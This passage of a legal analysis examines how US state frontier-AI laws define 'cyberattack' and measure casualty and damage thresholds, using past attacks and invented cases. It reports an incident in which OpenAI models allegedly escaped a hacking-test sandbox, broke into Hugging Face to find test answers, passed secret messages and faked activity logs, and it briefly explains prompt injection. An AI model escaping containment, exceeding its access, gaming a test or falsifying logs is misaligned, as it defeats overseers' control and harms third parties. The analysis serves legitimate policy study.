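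A state could argue from this structure that a cyberattack does not have to be a crime. Legislators may have wanted to spare the state from proving what a model knew or intended, as Louisiana's item on felonies might require. A developer could reply that courts read a word in a list in light of the words around it, and that because the other items are all serious crimes, "cyberattack" should at least mean something hostile or unauthorized. A court could accept both arguments by requiring an unauthorized act but not proof of the model's state of mind. Under that reading, a model that crashed its own user's servers by botching an update would not have committed a cyberattack.

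State computer-crime laws are the closest thing to a definition elsewhere in state law. Illinois's crime of computer tampering requires a person to act "knowingly" and includes obtaining data and exceeding the authority the owner gave. A judge could define "cyberattack" by borrowing the description of the act without the word "knowingly". But the Illinois legislature could easily have named computer tampering if it had wanted to refer to it, as Louisiana's bill names "unauthorized access to computer systems" among its felonies.

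The legislative history offers little guidance on what "cyberattack" means. In its summary of the final definition, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee repeats the clause without explaining the word.

### The federal definitions

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency whose security guidance many companies follow, keeps a glossary of terms from government documents. Its entry, NIST's *Cyber Attack*, gives four definitions:

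- The Defense Department's definition requires "noticeable denial effects", such as disruption or destruction, or manipulation that leads to denial in the physical world.
- A definition from NIST's guide to risk assessment depends on purpose. The attacker must aim to disrupt, disable, destroy or maliciously control a computing environment, destroy the integrity of data, or steal "controlled information".
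- A definition from NIST's guide to industrial control systems covers any attempt to gain unauthorized access, or to compromise a system's integrity, availability or confidentiality.
- The broadest definition covers "any kind of malicious activity" that attempts to collect, disrupt, deny, degrade or destroy information or the resources of an information system.

A lawyer could therefore find support in the entry for almost any position. NIST's *Glossary* also warns readers not to treat its entries as "official" or "preferred" definitions for a particular field, except for some quoted from federal laws and similar sources.

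The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 uses a different term, "cyber incident", which roughly means an event that, without lawful authority, actually endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, or endangers the system that holds it. An incident does not need a hostile purpose. A court would probably hesitate to treat "cyberattack" as equivalent to "cyber incident", because "attack" ordinarily suggests an attacker, whether a person or a model.

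The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a law for financial companies quoted in CIPedia's *Cyber Attack*, defines a cyberattack as a malicious incident caused by an attempt to "destroy, expose, alter, disable, steal or gain unauthorised access to" an asset, or to use it without authorization. An American court would not have to follow this definition, but it shows that a legislature can cover theft, intrusion and disruption in one sentence.

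### Cases on which the definitions disagree

The table shows how four of these texts apply to cases that may or may not count as cyberattacks, leaving aside the casualty and damage thresholds. The "access definition" is the one from NIST's guide to industrial control systems.

| Case | Defense Department definition | NIST access definition | Federal "cyber incident" | Illinois computer tampering |
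|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model copies records and changes nothing | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered if it acted "knowingly" |
| A model floods a website with traffic from servers it rents | Covered | Covered | Covered | Arguable |
| A security tester's model enters a system that the contract excluded, without disrupting it | Not covered | Covered | Probably covered | Covered if it acted "knowingly" |
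| A model attacks a practice network that its developer built for the purpose | Arguable | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Merely copying data seldom destroys property or hurts anyone, but it can. Suppose an unsupervised model copies and publishes a police database of informants, and criminals kill 60 of the informants. Under the Defense Department's definition, the model has not carried out a cyberattack, because the database still works. The state would have to argue instead that the copying was theft or that the model had evaded someone's control. Under the access definition, the copying is clearly a cyberattack. Ordinary usage seems to favor this broader definition, since news reports routinely describe large data thefts as cyberattacks.

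**Denial of service.** A model could flood an emergency call center with traffic without breaking into it, and callers who can't get through may die. The Defense Department's definition clearly covers the flood. A law based on access may not cover it, although Illinois's criminal code defines access broadly enough to include communicating with a computer. A court would very likely call the flood a cyberattack under SB 315, because the phrase "denial-of-service attack" is so common.

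Suppose a water utility hires a firm to test its billing system, and the firm's model, running unattended, moves into the pump controls and shuts them down. The utility authorized an attack on the billing system but not on the pump controls. The access definition and the tampering statute handle this case well because they depend on what the owner allowed. The definitions that require malice or a destructive purpose fit it poorly, since neither the firm nor the utility wanted damage. The federal reporting law excludes good-faith work that a system's owner specifically requests, but the utility did not request an attack on its pumps. A state that wants developers to plan for this kind of accident should prefer a definition based on authorization.

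The Hugging Face intrusion began as a test of AI models, and whether the models' actions count as a cyberattack changes as the events unfold. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that OpenAI had turned off the safety filters that normally block risky cyber activity and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. OpenAI had invited the models to attack whatever they attacked inside the sandbox, but it had not allowed their escape to the internet or the break-in that followed.

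The break-in at Hugging Face meets the access definition. The escape from the sandbox probably does too, even though the models got past OpenAI's own system. Either step meets the Defense Department's definition only if it disrupted something. SB 53's exception for evaluations applies only to the reporting of deceptive techniques, not to the cyberattack clause.

If a foreign intelligence service uses a model to copy government files, the definitions treat that espionage like any other copying. The Defense Department's definition leaves it out, while both of NIST's own definitions and the broadest entry in the glossary can cover it. The spy's identity matters only to other parts of the bills, such as the exclusion for lawful federal operations and the autonomy condition.

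### What agencies have said so far

California has the most experience with these provisions, but its officials have not explained what "cyberattack" means. Developers and the public can report critical safety incidents through the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The May 2026 version of that page did not define the word.

The office did not clarify the clause when it commented on the Hugging Face intrusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told legislators on August 10 that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. He may have meant that it was a cyberattack that did too little harm, or that it did not fit the list of incidents for some other reason. A spokesperson for the office said the law does not aim to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident, which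 is true but doesn't identify which incidents are cyberattacks.

On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the intrusion. His complaint alleges that OpenAI's models "launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face", according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). He used the word for an intrusion whose apparent aim was to copy test answers, so he would find it awkward to argue that a cyberattack requires disruption if he later sought penalties under SB 53.

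The complaint gives only one side's account, and the case may never produce a ruling on the clause. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes the claims as public nuisance and unfair competition, neither of which requires a judge to define "cyberattack."

New York's guidance so far seems procedural. The state's new AI office, DIGIT, opened its portal for developers on November 10. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that, according to the office's website, the 72-hour reporting period starts when a company determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* mentions further guidance on registration and on quarterly summaries of internal use. Neither account mentions a definition of "cyberattack", and Illinois's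 emergency agency does not appear to have published guidance on the term.

A federal definition could also enter through California's mechanism for accepting federal reporting rules, in the statute reproduced by CounselStack, or through New York's parallel mechanism, which IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes. The 2022 federal act would be a poor candidate because it mainly concerns companies that suffer cyber incidents, while the state laws concern developers of models that cause them.

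### How developers describe cyber risk

Until a court or agency defines "cyberattack", each developer's own framework largely determines what that developer tests for. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ranks models by their capabilities. A model reaches "high" in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "critical" if, among other possibilities, it can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In an August report on OpenAI's Astra model, Fortune (2026) similarly described the critical threshold as the ability to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously.

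The critical level resembles SB 53's clause, since a person who supplies only a broad goal probably provides little meaningful supervision. The high level, by contrast, can include models that mainly help human attackers. Both levels focus on breaking into systems, so a model that was good only at flooding websites with traffic might not reach either.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025 before SB 53 became law, listed three catastrophic outcomes under cybersecurity. Two are close to OpenAI's concerns: the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, and the automated discovery and exploitation of critical flaws in popular software. The third is widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. A model that talked thousands of people out of their savings would therefore be a cyber risk under Meta's framework, but hardly anyone would call that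 a cyberattack under SB 53, where it fits more naturally under "theft by false pretense".

These differences are legitimate in safety planning, since SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds, but they make the published frameworks hard to compare. If one company reports a low cyber risk and another a high one, a reader has to check whether they measured the same thing.

A company's safety framework can also be unclear. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". SB 53 penalizes a large developer for departing from its own framework, so an ambiguity in the framework can matter as much as one in the statute.

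### Whether legislators should define it

The best reason to leave "cyberattack" undefined is that methods of attack change. Suppose a model posts a web page with hidden instructions, another company's AI agent reads the page, and the agent deletes the company's files using its own valid password. This known weakness of AI agents is called *prompt injection*. The attacking model never logged in to the company's systems, so a definition based on unauthorized access might miss the attack, but the ordinary meaning of "cyberattack" covers it. Connecticut's definition already leaves out attacks that only copy data.

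Supporters of leaving the term undefined can also point to the bills' harm thresholds. If a law counts only mass casualties and billion-dollar losses, it doesn't have to settle whether scanning a server is a cyberattack. This argument works for most of these bills, but not for Louisiana's, which would have made some attacks on critical infrastructure reportable without any minimum harm. Thresholds also don't help a developer decide what to test before anything has happened.

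The thinking behind SB 53 offers a more general argument for leaving the term undefined. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a dilemma in which lawmakers can entrench bad rules by acting too early or leave people exposed by acting too late. SB 53 responds by gathering evidence from the companies first. A detailed definition in 2025 might have focused attention on the wrong attacks. But a broad definition would pose little of this risk, and legislators could revise it as the evidence came in.

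The first argument for defining "cyberattack" is fair notice. When Governor Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Her solution was to adopt California's definitions, but this arguably made the law less specific on this point because it introduced the word "cyberattack" without defining it.

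A developer could also argue that the clause is unconstitutionally vague, but that challenge would probably fail. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the US Supreme Court said that rules for businesses, and laws with civil penalties, can be less precise than criminal laws. "Cyberattack" also has a clear core meaning, even if its application to some cases is uncertain. The notice argument therefore supports drafting the clause more clearly better than it supports striking it down.

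Consistency between states also matters, because identical clauses produce comparable reports only if people read them the same way. If a flood of traffic from rented servers shut down emergency call centers in several states and 60 people died, one state might receive a report of a catastrophic cyberattack while another received no report.

A bad definition could make reporting worse, though. Arnold and Llerena argue that current laws make developers establish too many contested facts, such as whether a model was deceptive, before they have to report anything, even though reports are meant to uncover such facts. A definition that required malice would add another contested fact to establish. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving agencies narrow power to make rules on incident reporting, which would let officials correct the rules as they learn more.

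OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 does not use the word "cyberattack" or address intent. It covers copying but not disruption, so it would need additions to serve as a general definition.

On balance, a short definition seems worth having. It could cover unauthorized access to a computer or its data, even if nothing is changed, and unauthorized disruption of a computer or service by any technical means, without requiring malice. The words "by any technical means" would allow for new methods such as prompt injection, and the thresholds would still exclude minor attacks. New York is the most practical place to start because its new office could try a definition without waiting for the legislature. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms that the office can make rules.

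## The casualty and damage thresholds applied to cyberattacks

Most of these bills cover a cyberattack only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 or 100 people, depending on the bill, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Several attacks appear to have exceeded $1 billion. But the published totals combine repairs, lost sales and harm to other businesses, and California's phrase "damage to, or loss of, property" may not cover all of these.

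### What three large attacks cost

The three attacks below would not meet California's autonomy condition because people planned and launched them. They are useful here only as a guide to size.

In June 2017, Russian military hackers spread a destructive program known as NotPetya through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It wiped computers at companies around the world. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018) reports a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage. The drug company Merck, one of the largest victims, reported about $260 million in lost sales in its 2017 annual report, and a further $285 million, after insurance, for repairs and disrupted manufacturing.

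In February 2024, criminals used ransomware against Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group that processes medical claims, and many hospitals and pharmacies could not get paid for weeks. UnitedHealth put its own cost for the year at about $3.1 billion. About $2.2 billion of that was "direct response costs", which included restoring systems and extra medical bills the company paid because it had suspended some of its usual checks on care.

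A 2025 cyberattack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) stopped its factories for about five weeks. JLR recorded £196 million (about $260 million) of exceptional costs in its next quarterly accounts. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit that grades major attacks, estimated the total loss to the UK economy at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion). It expected more than half of the loss to fall on JLR and the rest on suppliers, dealers and local businesses.

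| Kind of loss | NotPetya | Change Healthcare | Jaguar Land Rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to equipment, software or data | Wiped computers, with no overall figure | Encrypted systems, with no separate figure | No separate figure |
| Repair and response | Merck: $285 million, including disrupted manufacturing | About $2.2 billion, including extra medical bills | About $260 million in the first accounts |
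| Lost revenue | Merck: about $260 million in 2017 | About $0.9 billion of business disruption at UnitedHealth | Most of JLR's own share of the total |
| Wider economic loss | More than $10 billion for all victims and all kinds of loss | Losses at hospitals and pharmacies, with no agreed total | Less than half of the $2.5 billion total |

### Which losses count as property

Destroyed equipment clearly counts as property damage under SB 53. Destroyed data and software should count too, because the act defines property as "tangible or intangible". Property damage is usually measured by the cost of repair, so the total should also include the cost of rebuilding a wiped network.

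Insurance law offers some support for treating data as property. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers after the NotPetya cyberattack, and in 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the policies' exclusion for acts of war did not apply. But those policies expressly covered the destruction or corruption of computer data, and SB 53 has no such wording. The size of Merck's claim also doesn't show how much of its loss was property damage, because such policies often cover business interruption too.

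Other response costs are harder to classify. A company that has lost its customers' records pays for lawyers, letters to customers and credit monitoring, none of which repairs anything. UnitedHealth's extra medical bills are even less like property damage. A ransom is closer to it, since the victim has lost money to an extortionist and California's Civil Code treats money as personal property.

Lost revenue matters most because it can be the largest part of a cyberattack's cost. JLR could not build cars, even though it still owned its factories and they were intact. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that businesses near a leaking gas well could not recover income lost when residents moved away, because the leak had not damaged the businesses' property. The case concerned negligence and does not control how a court would read SB 53, but it shows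 that California lawyers normally distinguish lost income from property damage.

The state could still argue that lost revenue counts. SB 53 excludes a fall in the value of equity, which is a purely financial loss, and that exclusion would be unnecessary if "property" covered only physical objects. Courts must also construe the act "liberally" to carry out its purposes, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer could reply, seemingly with the better argument, that shares are property someone already owns, whereas nobody owns a sale that has not happened.

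The drafting history leaves unclear whether purely financial losses count toward the threshold. In its July 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted the threshold as $1 billion "in damage to rights in money or property". By September, legislators had dropped "rights in money" and added "loss of", giving the text its present wording. They may have meant to exclude purely financial losses, but adding "loss of" makes stolen property easier to count, so they may simply have wanted a plainer phrase.

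### Michigan's "rights in money or property"

Michigan's HB 4668 includes the phrase "damages to rights in money or property", which is close to the one California dropped. It more clearly covers harm to a legal claim for payment. When a cyberattack took Change Healthcare offline, insurers already owed hospitals money for treating patients. A hospital that missed the deadline for submitting a claim, and so never got paid, lost a right in money.

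A claim like that is arguably intangible property in California too, so the two phrases may give the same result if the claim disappears entirely. They differ more when payment is only late. The hospital still has its property, but the attack has arguably damaged its right to be paid on time. Even then, the harm is the cost of the delay, such as interest on an emergency loan, not the full value of the claim. The billions of dollars that UnitedHealth lent to affected providers are not a measure of lost property.

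Michigan's wording does not clearly cover ordinary lost sales either. A parts supplier with a firm order from JLR has a right to payment, but a café outside the factory has no right to its usual lunchtime customers, and JLR had no right to the price of cars that nobody had yet agreed to buy.

A state lawyer would therefore try to rely on the word "damages", which usually means compensation. Compensation for interfering with a right can include lost profits, so JLR's lost production might count if the attack interfered with its rights in its factories and computer systems. But the Illinois bill that Michigan's resembles uses "damage", so this reading could make too much of a one-letter difference.

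These readings give very different totals for the same attack. The first accounts put JLR at roughly a quarter of the $1 billion threshold if only repair and response costs count, but its losses were more than double the threshold if all economic losses count. Change Healthcare may pass the threshold even if lost revenue is excluded, but only if enough of the $2.2 billion in response costs went on restoring systems. NotPetya probably passes on any reading, if all its victims count as part of one incident.

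A cyberattack that stops a large business for a month can cause large financial losses but little property damage, so an attack reported as costing a billion dollars may not meet the threshold. A cautious developer would still plan for such an attack, since its framework can set a stricter threshold than the statute does.

### One campaign with many victims

SB 53 does not define "single incident", but NotPetya fairly clearly counts as one, even though it hit many companies in many countries. The attackers released one program, which spread by itself and did most of its damage within a day or so.

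The 2023 attacks on users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program, are harder to count. A criminal group used one flaw to steal data from more than 2,000 organizations, breaking into each separately. A developer could count each theft as its own incident, while the state could count the whole campaign as one.

Insurers have argued for decades about how to count related losses, because many policies limit the payment for each "occurrence". After September 11, 2001, juries decided that the destruction of the World Trade Center was one occurrence under some insurers' policies and two under others, largely because the policies were worded differently. Many courts count occurrences by their cause rather than by the number of victims. If a court counted incidents under SB 53 that way, one instruction that led a model to attack 300 companies would probably produce a single incident, while 30 criminals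 who separately used the same model would produce 30, even if their attacks together cost $1.5 billion.

AI agents make it harder to decide what counts as one incident, because many copies of a model can work at once. An attack by hundreds of copies that share information and pursue the same target looks like one incident. If the same copies attack different companies over several months without coordinating, the attacks have only the model in common, which is probably not enough to make them one incident. Otherwise, everything a popular model ever did could count as a single incident. Michigan's phrase "through an incident" would probably lead to the same argument.

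### Counting injuries from an outage

Deaths are easier to define than property losses but harder to trace to a cyberattack. An attack on a hospital usually harms patients indirectly, by delaying a test result or diverting an ambulance, and those patients are already ill. In 2020, ransomware shut the emergency department of a hospital in Düsseldorf, and a woman died after an ambulance took her to another city. Prosecutors investigated the death but could not show that the delay had caused it.

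A lower standard of proof would be easier for courts and regulators to use. After a 2024 attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, one hospital trust concluded that a long wait for test results had contributed to a patient's death. That may be enough under SB 53, whose test is whether the developer's activity would "materially contribute" to the death, but it is less clearly enough under HB 4668, which requires that the activity "will result in" the death.

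Statistical studies can find evidence that cyberattacks caused deaths even when no individual death can be attributed to an attack. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) compares patients who were in a hospital when ransomware struck with similar patients at other times and places. It estimates that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. That range is close to SB 53's threshold of more than 50, but it covers many separate attacks over about five years. The total may be higher because the estimate leaves out patients without Medicare, but it gives little reason to think that any one attack came near the threshold.

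Death counts can also be disputed when electricity or water systems fail. Texas officially counted 246 deaths from the winter storm and power failures of February 2021, while BuzzFeed News estimated around 700 by analyzing excess deaths. Both figures are far above SB 53's threshold of 50, but if a cyberattack caused a smaller outage, a similar disagreement could decide whether the attack met the threshold. SB 53 also does not define "serious injury", so a week of stomach illness from contaminated water might not qualify, although a week in intensive care surely would.

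A developer only has to estimate such harm in advance for its framework, but for an incident report someone has to count the harm afterward, which may take months. SB 53 eases this slightly by letting developers amend reports after filing, so a developer that already believes the harm has passed the threshold need not wait for a final total. But it has no duty to report an attack on this ground while the known harm is below the threshold.

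### Four attacks compared

The table applies the bills to four invented attacks:

- **Directed attack:** Criminals use a frontier model to break into a retail chain and approve each of its steps. The attack destroys $1.5 billion of data, software and equipment.
- **Unsupervised attack:** A model does the same thing to the same retailer with nobody supervising it.
- **Water attack:** An unsupervised model breaks into a water utility and changes its chemical treatment, seriously injuring 70 people but doing little damage to property.
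- **Small intrusion:** An unsupervised model breaks into a technology company. Nobody is hurt and the loss is small.

Each case is a single incident to which the developer's model contributed materially. "Covered" means the harm fits the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, critical risk or critical harm.

| Bill | Directed attack, $1.5 billion | Unsupervised attack, $1.5 billion | Water attack, 70 injured | Small intrusion |
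|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (the model) | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Tennessee HB 1898, as summarized in March | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Massachusetts S 3178 | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
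| Connecticut SB 5 | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Utah HB 286 | Disputed | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Louisiana SB 474 | Not covered | Probably covered, as a felony | Covered | Not covered |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Covered if the model made it substantially easier or more likely | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Illinois HB 3506, as amended in March 2025 | Covered if the model made it substantially easier or more likely | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
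| Illinois SB 3444 | Not covered | Probably covered, as a crime | Not covered | Not covered |
| Minnesota HF 4532, as summarized | Unclear | Probably covered, as a crime | Probably covered, as a crime | Depends on the loss |

The first two columns differ because of the autonomy condition, which Michigan's bill and Illinois's HB 3506 do not apply to cyberattacks. Utah's entry depends on how a court would read the condition at the end of its clause. Minnesota's entry is unclear because the available summary is ambiguous about whether a model's criminal conduct has to be unsupervised.

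Under Louisiana's bill, an unsupervised cyberattack on a retailer has to qualify as a felony, because a retailer normally isn't critical infrastructure. Under SB 3444 and apparently Minnesota's bill, the attack has to qualify as a crime.

Michigan's bill covers more kinds of attack than California's, but its casualty threshold is more than 100 people, so it leaves out the water attack, which seriously injures 70. California's narrower clause covers the attack because the model acted alone and more than 50 people were seriously injured. If doctors could link only 45 of the injuries to the water, California's clause would not cover the attack either, but the attack would still meet Minnesota's threshold of 25.

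These results are based on actual harm, but the definitions concern foreseeable harm. An attack on a small town's water system that injures 70 people may show that the same model could be used to injure 500 in a city. A Michigan developer that learned of the attack would find it hard to justify leaving water systems out of its next risk assessment.

Under SB 3444, a developer benefits when an incident is covered. A developer that met the bill's conditions would be immune from a negligence claim over the unsupervised $1.5 billion attack, but not from claims by the 70 people injured by the water.

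The results for the retailer depend on the whole $1.5 billion being damage to property. The attack might instead have destroyed $500 million of data and equipment and cost the retailer $1 billion in sales while its shops were closed. In that case, the unsupervised attack would fall outside SB 53 and its close copies on the narrower reading of "property". It might fall outside Michigan's bill too, since the retailer had no right to money from future customers.

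### A real intrusion with little loss

In a real example of a small intrusion, OpenAI's models escaped a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of coordinated agents. The complaint treats this activity as one attack, which fits the cause-based reading of "single incident". It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Those events would not be a single incident merely because they involved one company's models.

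Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited and report no physical injury. The harm was therefore far below both thresholds in SB 53, even if all the time Hugging Face's engineers spent on the intrusion counts as property damage.

Only California's reporting law was in force in July 2026, and New York and Illinois copied its four kinds of critical safety incident into their own laws. Three require actual harm, which nobody has reported here. The fourth, on deceptive techniques, has no casualty or damage threshold, but it requires both deception and "materially increased catastrophic risk", and it exempts some evaluations.

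The law excludes an evaluation only if it was designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself, so KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running is too broad. OpenAI was testing hacking and did not set out to see whether its models would deceive it or attack another company. Arnold and Llerena also think that this part of the test is arguably met.

They were less sure in July about deception, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. Mission Local, citing findings that the research nonprofit METR published in late August, reports that agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is deceptive on almost any definition. The state official who told legislators that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" spoke on August 10, before METR's report.

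The remaining requirement is an increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy, because an intrusion with little loss falls far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. But the requirement concerns the risk that the incident demonstrates, and the loss may be small only because the models targeted test answers. Models that can escape a test environment and break into a company might do far more damage in a hospital or a water utility. The case for reporting is stronger than it looked in July, though still uncertain.

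The question would have been easier under the broader loss-of-control items in Nebraska's LB 1083, Massachusetts's S 3178 and, as summarized, Tennessee's HB 1898. OpenAI could still have disputed the increase in risk, but not the deception.

Michigan's bill, unusually, sets no list of reportable incidents. It instead requires a developer's safety protocol to describe when the developer will report an incident, and to whom. Because the bill requires developers to follow their protocols, a company that promised to report every escape from a test environment would have had to do so, but one that promised to report only mass casualties would not have had to report an escape that caused none.

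The state might also have learned of the risk from the summaries that SB 53 requires on internal use of models. If OpenAI assessed that risk after the intrusion, a summary was due on the regular schedule. The summary would have been confidential, though, and need not have described the intrusion. Arnold and Llerena also warn that a duty tied to risk assessments can tempt companies to do fewer or less rigorous assessments, unless the law sets minimum requirements.
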